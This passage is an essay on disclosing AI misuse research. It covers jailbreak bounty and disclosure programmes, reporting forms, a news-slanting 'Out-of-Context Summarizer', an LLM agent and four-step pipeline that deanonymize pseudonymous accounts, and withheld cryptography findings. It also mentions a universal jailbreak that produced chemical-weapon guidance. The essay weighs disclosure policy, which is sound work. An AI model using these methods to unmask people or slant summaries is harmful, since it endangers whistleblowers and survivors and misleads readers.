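Allen suggested that platforms prioritize reviewing accounts with the most followers, and recommended crowdsourced notes such as those on X. Both ideas follow from the finding that exposure accounted for most of the harm, but the Facebook study did not test either.

Hu and colleagues tested a monitor designed to detect misleading combinations of posts. For a given claim, it judges whether each post would establish the claim, only make it plausible, undermine it, or have no bearing on it. It raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none establishes it. It did so for 91 percent of the misleading sets and 4 percent of ordinary coverage of the same events. The models that read the posts made decisions that were between 5.6 and 29 percentage points more accurate when they were given the monitor's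 assessment.

The monitor is much less reliable at telling a misleading argument from a sound one. When the researchers built sets of posts in the same way around claims that were not rumours, the monitor found no post that established the claim in 61 percent of the sets. Good arguments often rest on several facts together, as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis did, and a rule that requires one decisive post will miss them. The monitor also has to be told which claim to check. A slanted summary leaves its claim unstated, so a moderator would first have to guess what readers would conclude.

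## Who can be told when there is no vendor and no patch?

A private report needs a recipient, and no vendor could have patched the weakness that the Out-of-Context Summarizer exploits. AI developers and researchers have opened several reporting channels since 2021, but most are meant for flaws in a particular product, and many exclude misuse even when it involves such a product.

### What AI developers accept

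*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company must accept the researcher, who then signs a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. Each company grades a report's severity against criteria that the researcher can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and harmful content from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

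Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks professionally and write partly from their own frustration. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Both writers suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, because a developer that documents a risk creates a record that could later help plaintiffs.

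Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report unsafe content to Google through the feedback buttons inside each product. The buttons also record the model version and the user's context, which Google's engineers need to diagnose the behaviour and correct it through "long-term, model-wide safety training". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for such problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that the fixes must take a long time, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried the buttons, they could complain about a single response but couldn't describe the method that produced it.

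Anthropic runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get one model, Claude Fable 5, to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without a nondisclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because the US government had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak within days of the model's launch. They would like Anthropic to handle weapons jailbreaks the same way.

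According to their own pages, the companies have changed some of their programmes but have not opened them generally. OpenAI has doubled the top reward of its biology bounty to $50,000 and made the programme permanent, which partly answers the complaint that such programmes run for only a month or two, but it is still private. Anthropic has closed its separate vulnerability disclosure programme and now sends those reports to its bug bounty.

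### Harm that was already possible

Some developers also reject reports because the harm isn't new. Google (2023) excluded from its rewards any harmful use of an AI product "that is already possible with other tools", such as getting an answer that is already online. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still contained this exclusion in March 2025, several months before Google moved AI reports to a new programme. OpenAI's safety bounty likewise excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines". OpenAI will consider a flaw outside the bounty's listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

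This is the "nothing new" claim again, now made by the company that would receive the report. It would exclude most of what a recombining tool does, though it makes sense for a company that pays for each report and doesn't want to buy answers anyone could look up. Suppose a researcher shows that a chatbot will gather scattered public records into a profile of a private citizen. A search engine can find each record but perhaps not the profile, and neither company's wording makes clear which of the two counts.

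A draft framework from Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google handles this better. Quartz (2026) reports that it scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technique counts as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. The Summarizer saves a troll a lot of time, so a rule like this would at least account for its main effect. But the framework covers only cyberattacks.

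### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes rules for when a developer should hear about a problem before the public does. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides problems into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
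- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

For most ordinary software flaws and a few of the most serious jailbreaks, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. If other companies' systems may have the same vulnerability, Transluce may tell those companies too.

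Behavioural flaws include most other problems with what a model says or does, such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in the time available, and whether secrecy would protect the public in the meantime. Publicity might do more good than secrecy if it helps consumers choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

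The policy covers flaws that Transluce finds while evaluating AI systems, so strictly it wouldn't apply to a program that researchers built to demonstrate misuse. If it were applied by analogy, the Summarizer would not count as a security vulnerability, because no specific fix exists. People also don't widely agree that selective summaries are undesirable, since columnists and lawyers produce them every day, so only the case-by-case rules are left. With no developer to make a fix, early notice has little purpose, which points towards publishing straight away. But the argument about consumers doesn't carry over well, because people who read a troll's summary never chose the tool that made it, so they can't switch to another as someone who learns that a chatbot flatters its users can.

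If the slant came from a company's own product, there would be a company to tell. Xia and colleagues found that AI browsers toned down articles favourable to Republicans much more often than articles hostile to them. A browser's developer could investigate that and perhaps correct it, so a private warning might help.

Under an exception in its policy, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, "especially for open weight models" and other systems that nobody could feasibly patch. Elsewhere, the policy treats the lack of a fix as a reason to skip the private warning. The two parts are compatible because the exception is for information that mainly helps attackers, such as details for making dangerous weapons. A formula for slanting news summaries is much less dangerous.

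### One form for many recipients

A researcher willing to report a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to find and complete a different form for each company. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built a form that can send one report to many places.

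The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. (If it does, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.) The answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a full report can have about 30. The software then produces a file that other organisations' computers can read. The reporter can download it or choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report names a model, the software adds that model's developer to the list.

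One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and vendors since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists will review a report from FLARE-AI and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. They can also publish a note to tell users about the flaw. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

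FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and co-authors for flaw disclosure by third parties, meaning people independent of the developer. The proposal came out of a 2024 workshop whose participants wanted standard reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share findings. Longpre and colleagues draw on it for their broad definition of a flaw, which covers anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects "from use of the AI system". This covers far more kinds of harm than a security bounty does, but it still requires a system with a flaw.

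Parts of the form would suit a recombining tool quite well. It has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, because researchers had pointed out that subtle misinformation can look minor for one person and be severe at scale. It also lets people answer "unknown" if they can't identify the system, but someone reporting the Summarizer would know what it was. If they named it, automatic routing would at best return the report to Jachim and colleagues, who developed and published the tool. The reporter could still send it by hand to an incident database, which would record the problem but couldn't fix it. The kinds of recipient that Longpre and colleagues describe don't include newspapers or fact-checkers.

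Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by one standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that the developers supply, and release figures on how quickly each company fixes its models. Such a body would be expensive to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British government bodies warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and asked how anyone should judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. Longpre and colleagues add that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports.

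A clearing house would be most useful for a harm that many products share. For example, several current models will slant a news summary on request, and a clearing house could raise this with all their developers at once. It could also grade a standalone tool and publish a warning about it, but it would have no developer to arrange a fix with.

### Who else could act

When there is no vendor, a researcher could still warn people who could limit the damage. None of them could remove the weakness, and they would need very different amounts of time to act.

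Social platforms probably have the most to gain from a private warning. A platform could compare posts with published articles and, where several sentences match, attach a link to the full text. Matching identical sentences is easy, so engineers might have a trial version within weeks, though a full release would more likely take months. The software would also flag honest quotations, but adding a link wouldn't harm an honest writer the way removing the post would. A platform can also look for accounts that post such summaries in bulk, which outsiders can't easily do. However, a lightly moderated network such as Parler might not want to help.

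The publishers whose text the tool reuses could act faster but achieve less. Vox and Breitbart could have started blocking repeated automated requests within days. But a troll needs only a few hundred of their pages to train the classifier, and can manually paste in the article to be summarised. If somebody notices a misleading summary, the publisher of the original article can post a reply the same day. It can also rewrite a headline or sentence that people keep misusing, as The Washington Post eventually did with its headline about vaccinated people and COVID deaths.

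Fact-checkers can't check a summary before someone posts it, and after that they could probably publish an explanation in a day or two. An earlier warning would still be useful if it led them to compare the impression a summary gives with the whole article instead of checking each sentence. Learning to do this well would take longer than a day or two, since even the trained annotators who worked with Glockner and colleagues missed some gaps in an argument.

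Readers are most affected and can protect themselves in a few minutes by opening the original article. Researchers can't privately warn everyone who reads the news, so they have to publish the warning. The journalist whose sentences the tool has selected is easier to reach and can object immediately, but researchers can't know which journalist to warn until someone has chosen an article.

Developers of language models could have done nothing about the Summarizer in 2021, because it didn't use a language model. They could now train their models to refuse requests for slanted summaries, or to label the results as one-sided. GPT-5.2's frequent refusal to argue for conspiracy theories suggests that developers can change such behaviour. If Google's account of content problems is right, the change would take months. Refusals would also inconvenience teachers who have an honest use for slanted summaries,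 and a troll could go back to the Summarizer.

### An implant whose maker has closed

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the implant's software, but patients still have it and doctors are still giving it to new patients. Kohno had faced a version of this problem in 2008, as co-author of a study that found flaws in a real implant.

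The imagined case is deliberately simpler than a real one. No attacker will ever exploit the flaw, even if everyone knows about it, and other researchers would learn nothing from it. News shared with any large group, such as all the doctors who treat the condition, will eventually reach the public, so the researchers must tell everybody or nobody.

Someone who judges actions by their consequences would keep quiet about the flaw. The device adds ten years to a patient's life, and some patients would refuse it or have it removed if they heard about the flaw. Others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that will never come. Someone who starts from duties and rights would disclose the flaw, even if most patients would rather not know, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice about what is in their bodies.

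Kohno and colleagues designed the case so that the two approaches would lead to different answers, and they don't say which is right. They expect real researchers would try to avoid the choice, for example by handing the decision to the US Food and Drug Administration, which could work with doctors on a message that didn't cause panic. Lent and colleagues also mention telling only a computer emergency response team or a trusted group of specialists. They say that problems like this one led to the creation of such teams.

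Some of this reasoning applies to a recombining tool. A reader who learns how easily true sentences can mislead may stop trusting accurate news, much as a patient might give up a device that works. But trolls could use the Summarizer, so its developers can't assume that the risk of attack is zero. Kohno and colleagues note that if publication makes attacks more likely, even someone who reasons from rights has to consider the rights of the additional victims. The right to know is also weaker here, because a newspaper reader hasn't had surgery and can stop reading at any time. To make an informed choice, a patient needs to know that the implant has a flaw, but doesn't need instructions for exploiting it.

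The institutions differ too. The implant's maker is gone, but doctors, hospital records and a medical device regulator remain, while no comparable regulator oversees how Americans quote their newspapers.

### Publish now or never

The lack of a patch supports two opposite conclusions. One is that the researcher may as well publish immediately, because an embargo protects users only while a vendor prepares a fix. The other is that the researcher shouldn't publish at all, because publishing an attack is defensible mainly when a fix exists or publicity will produce one.

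Both arguments are sound as far as they go, and a simple example shows why they diverge. Suppose that publishing a software flaw would cause ten extra attacks a week until the vendor releases a patch in week 8. After that, publication would prevent two attacks a week, because other programmers would avoid the same mistake. The best time to publish is week 8. Without a patch, nothing changes in week 8, and the best time depends on which effect is larger from the start. (All the figures are invented.)

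| Situation | Effect of publishing, weeks 1 to 8 | Effect afterwards | Best time to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor releases a patch in week 8 | 10 more attacks a week | 2 fewer a week | Week 8 |
| No patch, and the warning mainly helps the public | 2 fewer a week | 2 fewer a week | Now |
| No patch, and the method mainly helps attackers | 10 more a week | 10 more a week | Never |

When there is no patch, a fixed embargo is the wrong choice whether publication does more good than harm or the reverse, because waiting either delays the good or only postpones the harm. The lack of a patch is therefore a good argument against a 90-day delay, but it doesn't settle whether to publish. To decide that, researchers have to estimate who gains more, as Jachim and colleagues tried to do.

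Even without a patch, it makes sense to delay publishing if some other change will make it less harmful by a known date. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 relied on a similar idea. For a tool that recombines existing sources, the most likely change is that a social platform gets its link-matching software ready. A researcher would have reason to wait three months if the platform said it needed that long, but no reason to wait if it didn't reply.

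## How much of a demonstration should be released?

Researchers who decide to publish a misuse demonstration still have to choose how much of it to include. They could describe only the general idea or post a program that anyone can run. Most papers fall in between. Each added detail saves attackers some work and gives defenders some information, but it rarely helps both equally.

### From an idea to a finished tool

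The table estimates how useful each level of detail about the Out-of-Context Summarizer would have been in 2021. The times are guesses for a competent programmer.

| What the researchers release | What a troll saves | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| The bare idea | Having to think of it | A reason to send readers to the full article |
| Results | A trial to see whether it works | Some sense of how serious the problem is |
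| An outline of the method | A few wrong turns | Clues to the traces it leaves, such as a stray "however" |
| Exact settings | An afternoon of adjustment | The ability to reproduce the same summaries |
| Code | A day or two of programming | The same day or two |
| Data | A few hours of collecting articles | Examples for training and comparing detectors |
| A finished tool with a simple interface | All the remaining work, and the need to program | Little beyond the code, except something to show a class |

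For some defences, it is enough to know the idea behind a demonstration. When Jachim and colleagues wrote their paper, Twitter had recently tested a message that reminded users to read an article before sharing it. A platform can show such a message without seeing the formula, but engineers need more detail to build a detector.

Researchers can also release data without code, but the choice of data matters. A troll could use the sentences from Vox and Breitbart to train the classifier. A set of finished summaries labelled by readers would help a troll very little, but defenders could test a detector on it.

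Code and a finished tool differ mainly in which attackers they help, so researchers partly choose who benefits when they decide what to release. Jachim and colleagues placed the Summarizer in Shevlane and Dafoe's "script kiddie" case, where almost anyone can use the published knowledge. That would be true of a push-button tool, but someone who has only the paper still has to write the program. The paper therefore mainly helps people who can program but hadn't thought of the idea.

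### Four ways that true information can be dangerous

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by what the information consists of.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus or the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared team that had the idea of using fission to make a bomb could work out the rest. Even proof that something is possible can help such a team, because they know their effort won't be wasted.

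An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to information that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for an effective one. A paper that singles out an especially effective method shortens that search. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that discussing an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

A template hazard arises when others imitate an example, and researchers can create one by the way they publish. Happe and Cito traced the habit of not reporting jailbreaks in hacking-agent research to two early papers, which later researchers seem to have used as a template.

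Leaving out code and settings reduces only the data hazard, which was probably the smallest of the Summarizer's four hazards because its parts were standard software. The attention hazard comes from the paper's suggestions for further misuse. Jachim and colleagues point out, for example, that a troll could post large numbers of slanted summaries to learn what Twitter's moderation lets through. They could have cut some of these suggestions without weakening the demonstration, although moderators might also have wanted to read them.

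The concept of an attention hazard is also the most direct reply to the "nothing new" defence, which assumes that information that is already public can do no more damage. But Bostrom set out only to catalogue possible harms, not to estimate how common or serious they are. The Summarizer paper seems to have attracted little notice, so its attention hazard was probably small.

### Matching anonymous accounts to real people

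Lermen, Swanson and colleagues faced the same choice with a more dangerous method. Their February 2026 paper, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, reported that language models can work out who is behind a pseudonymous account from its public posts. Like the Summarizer, their system depends on existing material, but it links that material to reveal a fact that the account's owner may have tried to hide. The researchers list abuse survivors, activists and whistleblowers among the people it could endanger.

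Their first system was an agent, a language model that can search the web and choose what to look up next. The researchers gave it a summary of what a person had revealed in posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The agent searched for people who matched the summary, weighed the evidence, and either named someone or declined to guess.

The agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and declined 86 times (the published counts add up to 337), so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between one and four dollars, and the researchers say that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. The agent did less well on Reddit, where it identified 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had posted about their careers, with one wrong answer. Lermen and colleagues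 suggest that the career posts contained fewer distinctive details.

The agent relied on commercial web search, which made it hard to tell how much of the success came from the model. The researchers therefore built a separate pipeline that doesn't search the web. It starts from a profile on LinkedIn, a professional networking site, and looks for the same person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts:

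1. A language model condenses each person's posts into a short biography.
2. Software converts every biography into a list of numbers, so that similar biographies get similar lists, and retrieves the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. One model picks the best match or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
4. The stronger model also gives a confidence score, and the system answers only when the score is above a chosen threshold.

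The pipeline found the right account for 45.1 percent of 987 people, or about 445, with a threshold strict enough to make 99 percent of its answers correct. Without the model's reasoning in the third and fourth steps, it found the right account for 4.4 percent. An older method did so for 0.1 percent, or one person.

That last comparison exaggerates the progress somewhat. The older method adapts the one Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings, and Lermen and colleagues had to apply it to 332 attributes such as employers and programming languages. It does far better on the kind of data it was designed for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) reports that the older method identified 56.0 percent of people in a sparse set of Netflix ratings, while agents identified 79.2 percent. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, their own pipeline found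 only 2.8 percent at the strict threshold. People who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both places were much easier to find than people who had mentioned one.

### Knowing the right answer without exposing anyone

To score such a system, researchers need to know who each account belongs to. Identifying people who are in hiding would itself cause the harm that the study warns about.

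Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing Hacker News users who had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. A language model deleted names, web addresses, usernames and anything else that would lead straight to the person, but left general details such as a university, a city or a hobby. The system then had to recover the link that the person had already published. For some of the Reddit tests, the researchers instead split one person's posts into two artificial accounts, by community or by date, and had the system match them.

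Lermen and colleagues made one exception, for scientists who had not linked themselves to their interviews. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and the researchers ran their agent on 33 of them. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They did not publish the names, and they point out that an earlier paper had already carried out much the same test. USENIX would not accept that paper as sufficient justification, since under its 2026 rules, authors should not rely on precedent.

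Choosing people who had identified themselves makes the results look better than they would be in practice. Someone who links to a LinkedIn profile probably doesn't worry much about anonymity, and may have mentioned an employer or a home town many times, details that remain after the name is deleted. The split accounts have a similar problem, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one.

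Lermen and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated how many people the system can find. They argue, however, that it shouldn't make more wrong guesses on ordinary profiles than it did in the tests. This is less certain, because everyone in the LinkedIn test had a Hacker News account to find. Suppose an attacker looks for 10,000 people, of whom only 1,000 have an account. The system finds 450 of the 1,000 and gives a wrong answer for five, so it is right 99 percent of the time among people who have accounts. If it also names a wrong account for one in 200 of the other 9,000, that adds 45 mistakes, and only 450 of its 500 answers are right. (These figures are invented.)

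The researchers examined this problem in one of their Reddit tests. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, a version of the pipeline could find about 9 percent of the people who had one, with 90 percent of its answers correct. So the threat remains, even though the bias makes the headline figures too high.

### What Lermen and colleagues kept back

Lermen and colleagues withheld the agent, its exact prompts, its tool settings, the pipeline's code and the processed data. They did publish the stages of the method, the names of most of the models, the formulas for the older method they compared it with, and detailed results.

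Their ethics section relies partly on the "nothing new" claim, saying that they are "not introducing novel attack vectors but documenting existing risks" and that any moderately sophisticated attacker could already do what they did. They expect later models to let almost anyone use the method, so they wanted to warn people while it still took some effort. But they also say that releasing the code would "needlessly make it trivial" to try the attack on people who really are anonymous.

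These two positions are compatible if they are about different attackers. A skilled attacker gains little from either the paper or the code. A jealous former partner who can't program gains little from the paper but a lot from ready-to-run code.

The paper is not entirely consistent about what it releases and what it withholds. An appendix prints the main prompts for the Reddit pipeline, and a competent programmer could probably connect them into a working system within a few days. The paper doesn't explain why it treats this pipeline differently from the agent, but the difference may be deliberate, because the pipeline only matches one pseudonymous account to another, while the agent produces a real name.

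Most of the defences that Lermen and colleagues propose don't depend on the missing parts. Platforms can limit how quickly a program may read users' posts, detect automated copying, and restrict bulk downloads, and users can reveal less about themselves. The group's summary on the forum LessWrong, *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describes restricting access to data as the most effective short-term measure. But the paper also suggests that researchers who plan to publish a dataset could first test whether an agent can identify the people in it, and without the original agent, each team has to build its own.

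### Why the Summarizer's authors printed the formulas

Jachim and colleagues, by contrast, printed the scoring formula and all three constants in the length weight. They also named the software libraries and the news sites, because they thought the idea alone was enough for an attacker.

Both groups believed that capable attackers could manage without the details, yet one group withheld them and the other printed them. The likely harm explains much of the difference, because exposing a whistleblower can't be undone, while a reader misled by a summary can still open the article. The details also differ in how much they would help an attacker. Jachim and colleagues chose their constants for quick experiments and said that users could change them or drop the length weight, so a troll without them would pick others. The instructions for a web-searching agent may take much longer to get right.

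Printing the details also let readers see that the 93 percent precision measures only the sorting of sentences by outlet. If the paper had included only the idea and the headline figure, a platform might have thought the tool was much better at deception than the evidence showed.

### A weakness that attackers may not know

The case for withholding is much stronger when the knowledge is new. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet by keeping data private and proving who sent it. Both companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models.

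They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement includes what most defenders need. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They don't immediately threaten the public or affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A bank can therefore protect itself by moving to those standards, even if its engineers don't know how the attack works. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

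They don't expect the secret to last forever. "American labs are not the only research labs", they write, and the announcement itself creates an idea hazard because rivals learn from it that there is something to find. But the secret only has to last until enough organisations have switched to a newer, safer alternative, so a delay is useful. Hiding the Summarizer would also have caused a delay, but people had no newer, safer way of reading the news to adopt in the meantime.

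Anthropic was more open when nobody's data was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

### What withholding costs

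Secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses did immediate harm, because people guessed at what they hadn't been told. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports increasingly dire speculation online, with some people fearing that attackers could already break the main methods in use, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. Much of this came before the joint statement, so releasing a little more information earlier might have prevented some of it.

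Bostrom also warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. For example, *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Outsiders also can't check a result they can't see. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack, such as the one on HAWK, is very easy to verify, because the researchers can hand over the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need a formal proof that a computer can check, and even then experts have to read the theorem statement to confirm that it means what the researchers say. The public has neither code nor a proof for the December findings.

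The same difficulty applies to the 226 Hacker News users. If another team builds an agent and identifies only a third of its targets, nobody can easily tell whether Lermen and colleagues overstated their result or the new agent is worse. Giving a few outside researchers private access would help, but someone has to decide who qualifies.

When code is withheld, defenders have to spend working hours rebuilding it, as Lent and colleagues complained. The Summarizer would have taken little time, because a defender could rebuild it about as quickly as a troll could. A system with many parts takes longer, and rebuilding it is hardest for fact-checkers and small charities that employ no programmers. Withholding code is meant to create the same difficulty for attackers. Whether it helps on balance depends on which side has more people who can't build the tool themselves.

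A simple idea gets out even when the prompts are withheld. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* appeared in March 2026, a month after the study by Lermen and colleagues, and found that agents could identify people without any specially designed software. In one controlled test, GPT-5 picked out the right person in 19 of 20 cases when asked to. The team had probably started work before February, so this looks more like independent discovery than copying. Either way, withholding the earlier study's prompts didn't stop a capable group from getting similar results. It may still have stopped less skilled people, whose failures wouldn't show up in published papers.

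### Limiting a release in other ways

Leaving out details is only one way to limit a release. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies, researchers and civil society groups, has published six recommendations for responsible publication, aimed at individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. In its accompanying guidance, the Partnership treats openness as a spectrum and says that in most cases the responsible choice is to publish as openly as possible. Where there is a risk, it suggests four things researchers can vary.

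Researchers can release work in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, wait until defences are ready, announce a fixed release date, or set a date for reconsidering. They can also tie the release to an event, such as another group being about to publish. They can limit the audience by asking people to apply for access. They can decide separately whether to release the insights, the data, the model, the code, and an interface that lets people use the system without seeing how it works. They can also attach conditions through a licence or a contract.

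Several of these would have suited the Summarizer. Jachim and colleagues could have put up a web page showing slanted summaries of a dozen fixed articles. Teachers and fact-checkers could have seen what the method does without trolls being able to submit their own articles. The researchers could then have shared the code with people working on detectors.

According to the Partnership on AI, such measures may not prevent misuse, but they make it less convenient, which keeps some people out and gives others time to prepare. Checking who deserves access takes work, and a licence won't deter someone willing to break it. Researchers who delay publication may lose credit for a discovery, although they can publish a cryptographic hash of the paper to prove later that they had it, much as Anthropic does with software flaws. A conference that requires open data may reject papers that withhold it.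 The guidance also warns that a company could call a restrictive policy responsible when its real purpose is to protect its intellectual property.

It also warns that researchers may publish only the parts of a project they judge safe, and a student may then rebuild the whole system from them. This applies directly to tools that recombine existing sources. The idea behind the Summarizer is nearly enough on its own to rebuild it. Once Jachim and colleagues had decided to publish that idea, the decision that still mattered was whether to give people who can't program a finished tool.
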